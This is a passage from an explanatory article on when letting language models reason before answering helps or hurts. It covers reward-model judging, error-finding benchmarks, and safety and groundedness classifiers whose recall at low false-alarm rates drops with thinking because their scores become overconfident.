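In the reasoning category, thinking corrected about 90 percent of the wrong verdicts and overturned 2 percent of the right ones. But judging a piece of reasoning often means redoing it, so this gain may be the same one seen in logic and mathematics. The 18.6-point gain on Chat Hard, which contains pairs of responses that differ in subtle ways, is better evidence that thinking helps on other kinds of tasks.

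On safety questions, thinking raised the same judge's score from 84.2 to 87.7 percent, but a prompt with a checklist of what a safe answer should contain raised it to 95.3 percent without thinking. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below 50 percent on Chat Hard in both modes, which is worse than choosing between the two responses at random.

Finding the first mistake in someone else's reasoning is a harder kind of judging. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on this with solutions to science and logic problems, scoring their handling of both flawed and sound solutions. Thinking raised GPT-5.5's average score from 50.1 to 58.9, and the other six models also improved.

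With thinking, three of the seven models did worse on analogies and the other four, including GPT-5.5, did better. Sun and colleagues suggest that the losses come from overthinking, because analogies depend on surface similarities of meaning. The three smaller Qwen3 models also lost points on abductive problems, which ask for the most likely cause of something, while Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.5 gained more than 10 points. The type of problem therefore only partly predicts whether thinking helps.

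### When false alarms are costly

A company that blocks unsafe messages must avoid blocking many safe ones. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) studied how thinking affects classifiers under this constraint. The two tasks were detecting unsafe text and detecting answers that the supplied documents don't support.

The recall measured here is the share of true cases, such as unsafe messages, that the classifier catches, not the ability to remember facts. The classifier gives each message a score between 0 and 1, and the operator blocks messages that score above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also lets more unsafe messages through.

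Suppose a classifier scores 1,000 safe messages and 100 unsafe ones, and the operator will accept false alarms on 1 percent of the safe messages, or ten. Without thinking, ten safe messages and 40 unsafe ones score above 0.7, so a threshold of 0.7 gives a recall of 40 percent. With thinking, 75 unsafe messages score above 0.99, but so do 30 safe ones, which is too many false alarms. The operator has to raise the threshold to 0.999, where ten safe messages and 14 unsafe ones remain. Recall falls to 14 percent, even though thinking may make the classifier more accurate at the ordinary threshold of 0.5.

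The invented recall figures are close to the real ones. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, a version of Llama-3-8B trained for the task had an average recall (the share of unsafe texts it caught) of 40.0 percent without thinking and 13.8 percent with thinking across nine safety tests. At the ordinary threshold, the thinking version caught 76.9 percent of unsafe texts but also flagged 15.3 percent of safe ones. Thinking generally raised accuracy across the study, by up to 11.1 points for the models trained on these tasks.

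Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss to overconfidence. With thinking, most scores were close to 0 or 1, whereas many scores without thinking fell between 0.3 and 0.7. When they cut off one chain of thought after each token, the score of a safe message rose from 0.09 to 0.99 as the reasoning went on. The average score also rose in other false alarms, but partly because they selected messages that had ended up with high scores.

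A limit of 1 percent also makes the result depend on very few messages. With 500 safe messages, the five or six with the highest scores determine the threshold. Because the same pattern appears across many tests and models, chance is unlikely to explain it overall, but chance could explain the result of any one test.

CovidQA, a test of answers about Covid-19, was one exception. Thinking raised the recall of the reasoning model QwQ-32B from 26.6 to 70.6 percent at the same false alarm rate, and averaging the scores with and without thinking raised it to 79.2 percent.

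Whether thinking helped or hurt depended on the source of the score. When Chegini and colleagues used the probability of the label "Unsafe", thinking lowered QwQ-32B's average recall on the safety tests from 30.6 to 16.8 percent. When they asked the model to state its confidence as a number instead, thinking raised recall from 10.0 to 15.5 percent. The stated numbers gave lower recall than the label probability both with and without thinking.

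### What predicts the effect

Thinking may help more when the useful steps can be put into words. This fits the results for faces, which people recognise by the arrangement of features rather than by a list of them, and the small gains on pictures. It doesn't fit the results for palindromes or vehicles. Thinking made those worse even though a model could write down a simple procedure for each task, so being able to state a good method doesn't ensure that the model will use it.

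The effect of thinking also depends on how accurate the direct answers are, as the break-even formula implies. Thinking corrected about 56 percent of the judge's wrong verdicts in both Chat and Chat Hard. But only 5 percent of its direct verdicts were wrong in Chat, so the net gain was 0.8 points there, compared with 18.6 in Chat Hard. Direct accuracy also affects how much thinking can hurt. Liu and colleagues tested eight models on artificial grammars with and without a chain of thought. With it, all eight scored between 52 and 68 percent regardless of their direct scores, so GPT-4o, which had the highest direct score, could lose the most.

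A model's accuracy without thinking doesn't reliably predict whether thinking will help or hurt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97.8 percent of the faces without thinking and lost 3 points with it, while Claude 3 Opus started at 44 percent and lost 14. Qwen3.6-27B's score on palindromes without thinking was about the same whether it was given no examples or one, yet thinking helped when it had no examples and hurt when it had one.

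Whether a change in the model's answers counts as an improvement can depend on how researchers score them. For example, thinking can make a safety classifier better for sorting a balanced set of messages but worse for blocking messages automatically. Someone choosing whether to use thinking therefore needs to know how harmful each kind of error would be before comparing the two modes, and then test both on examples of the actual task.
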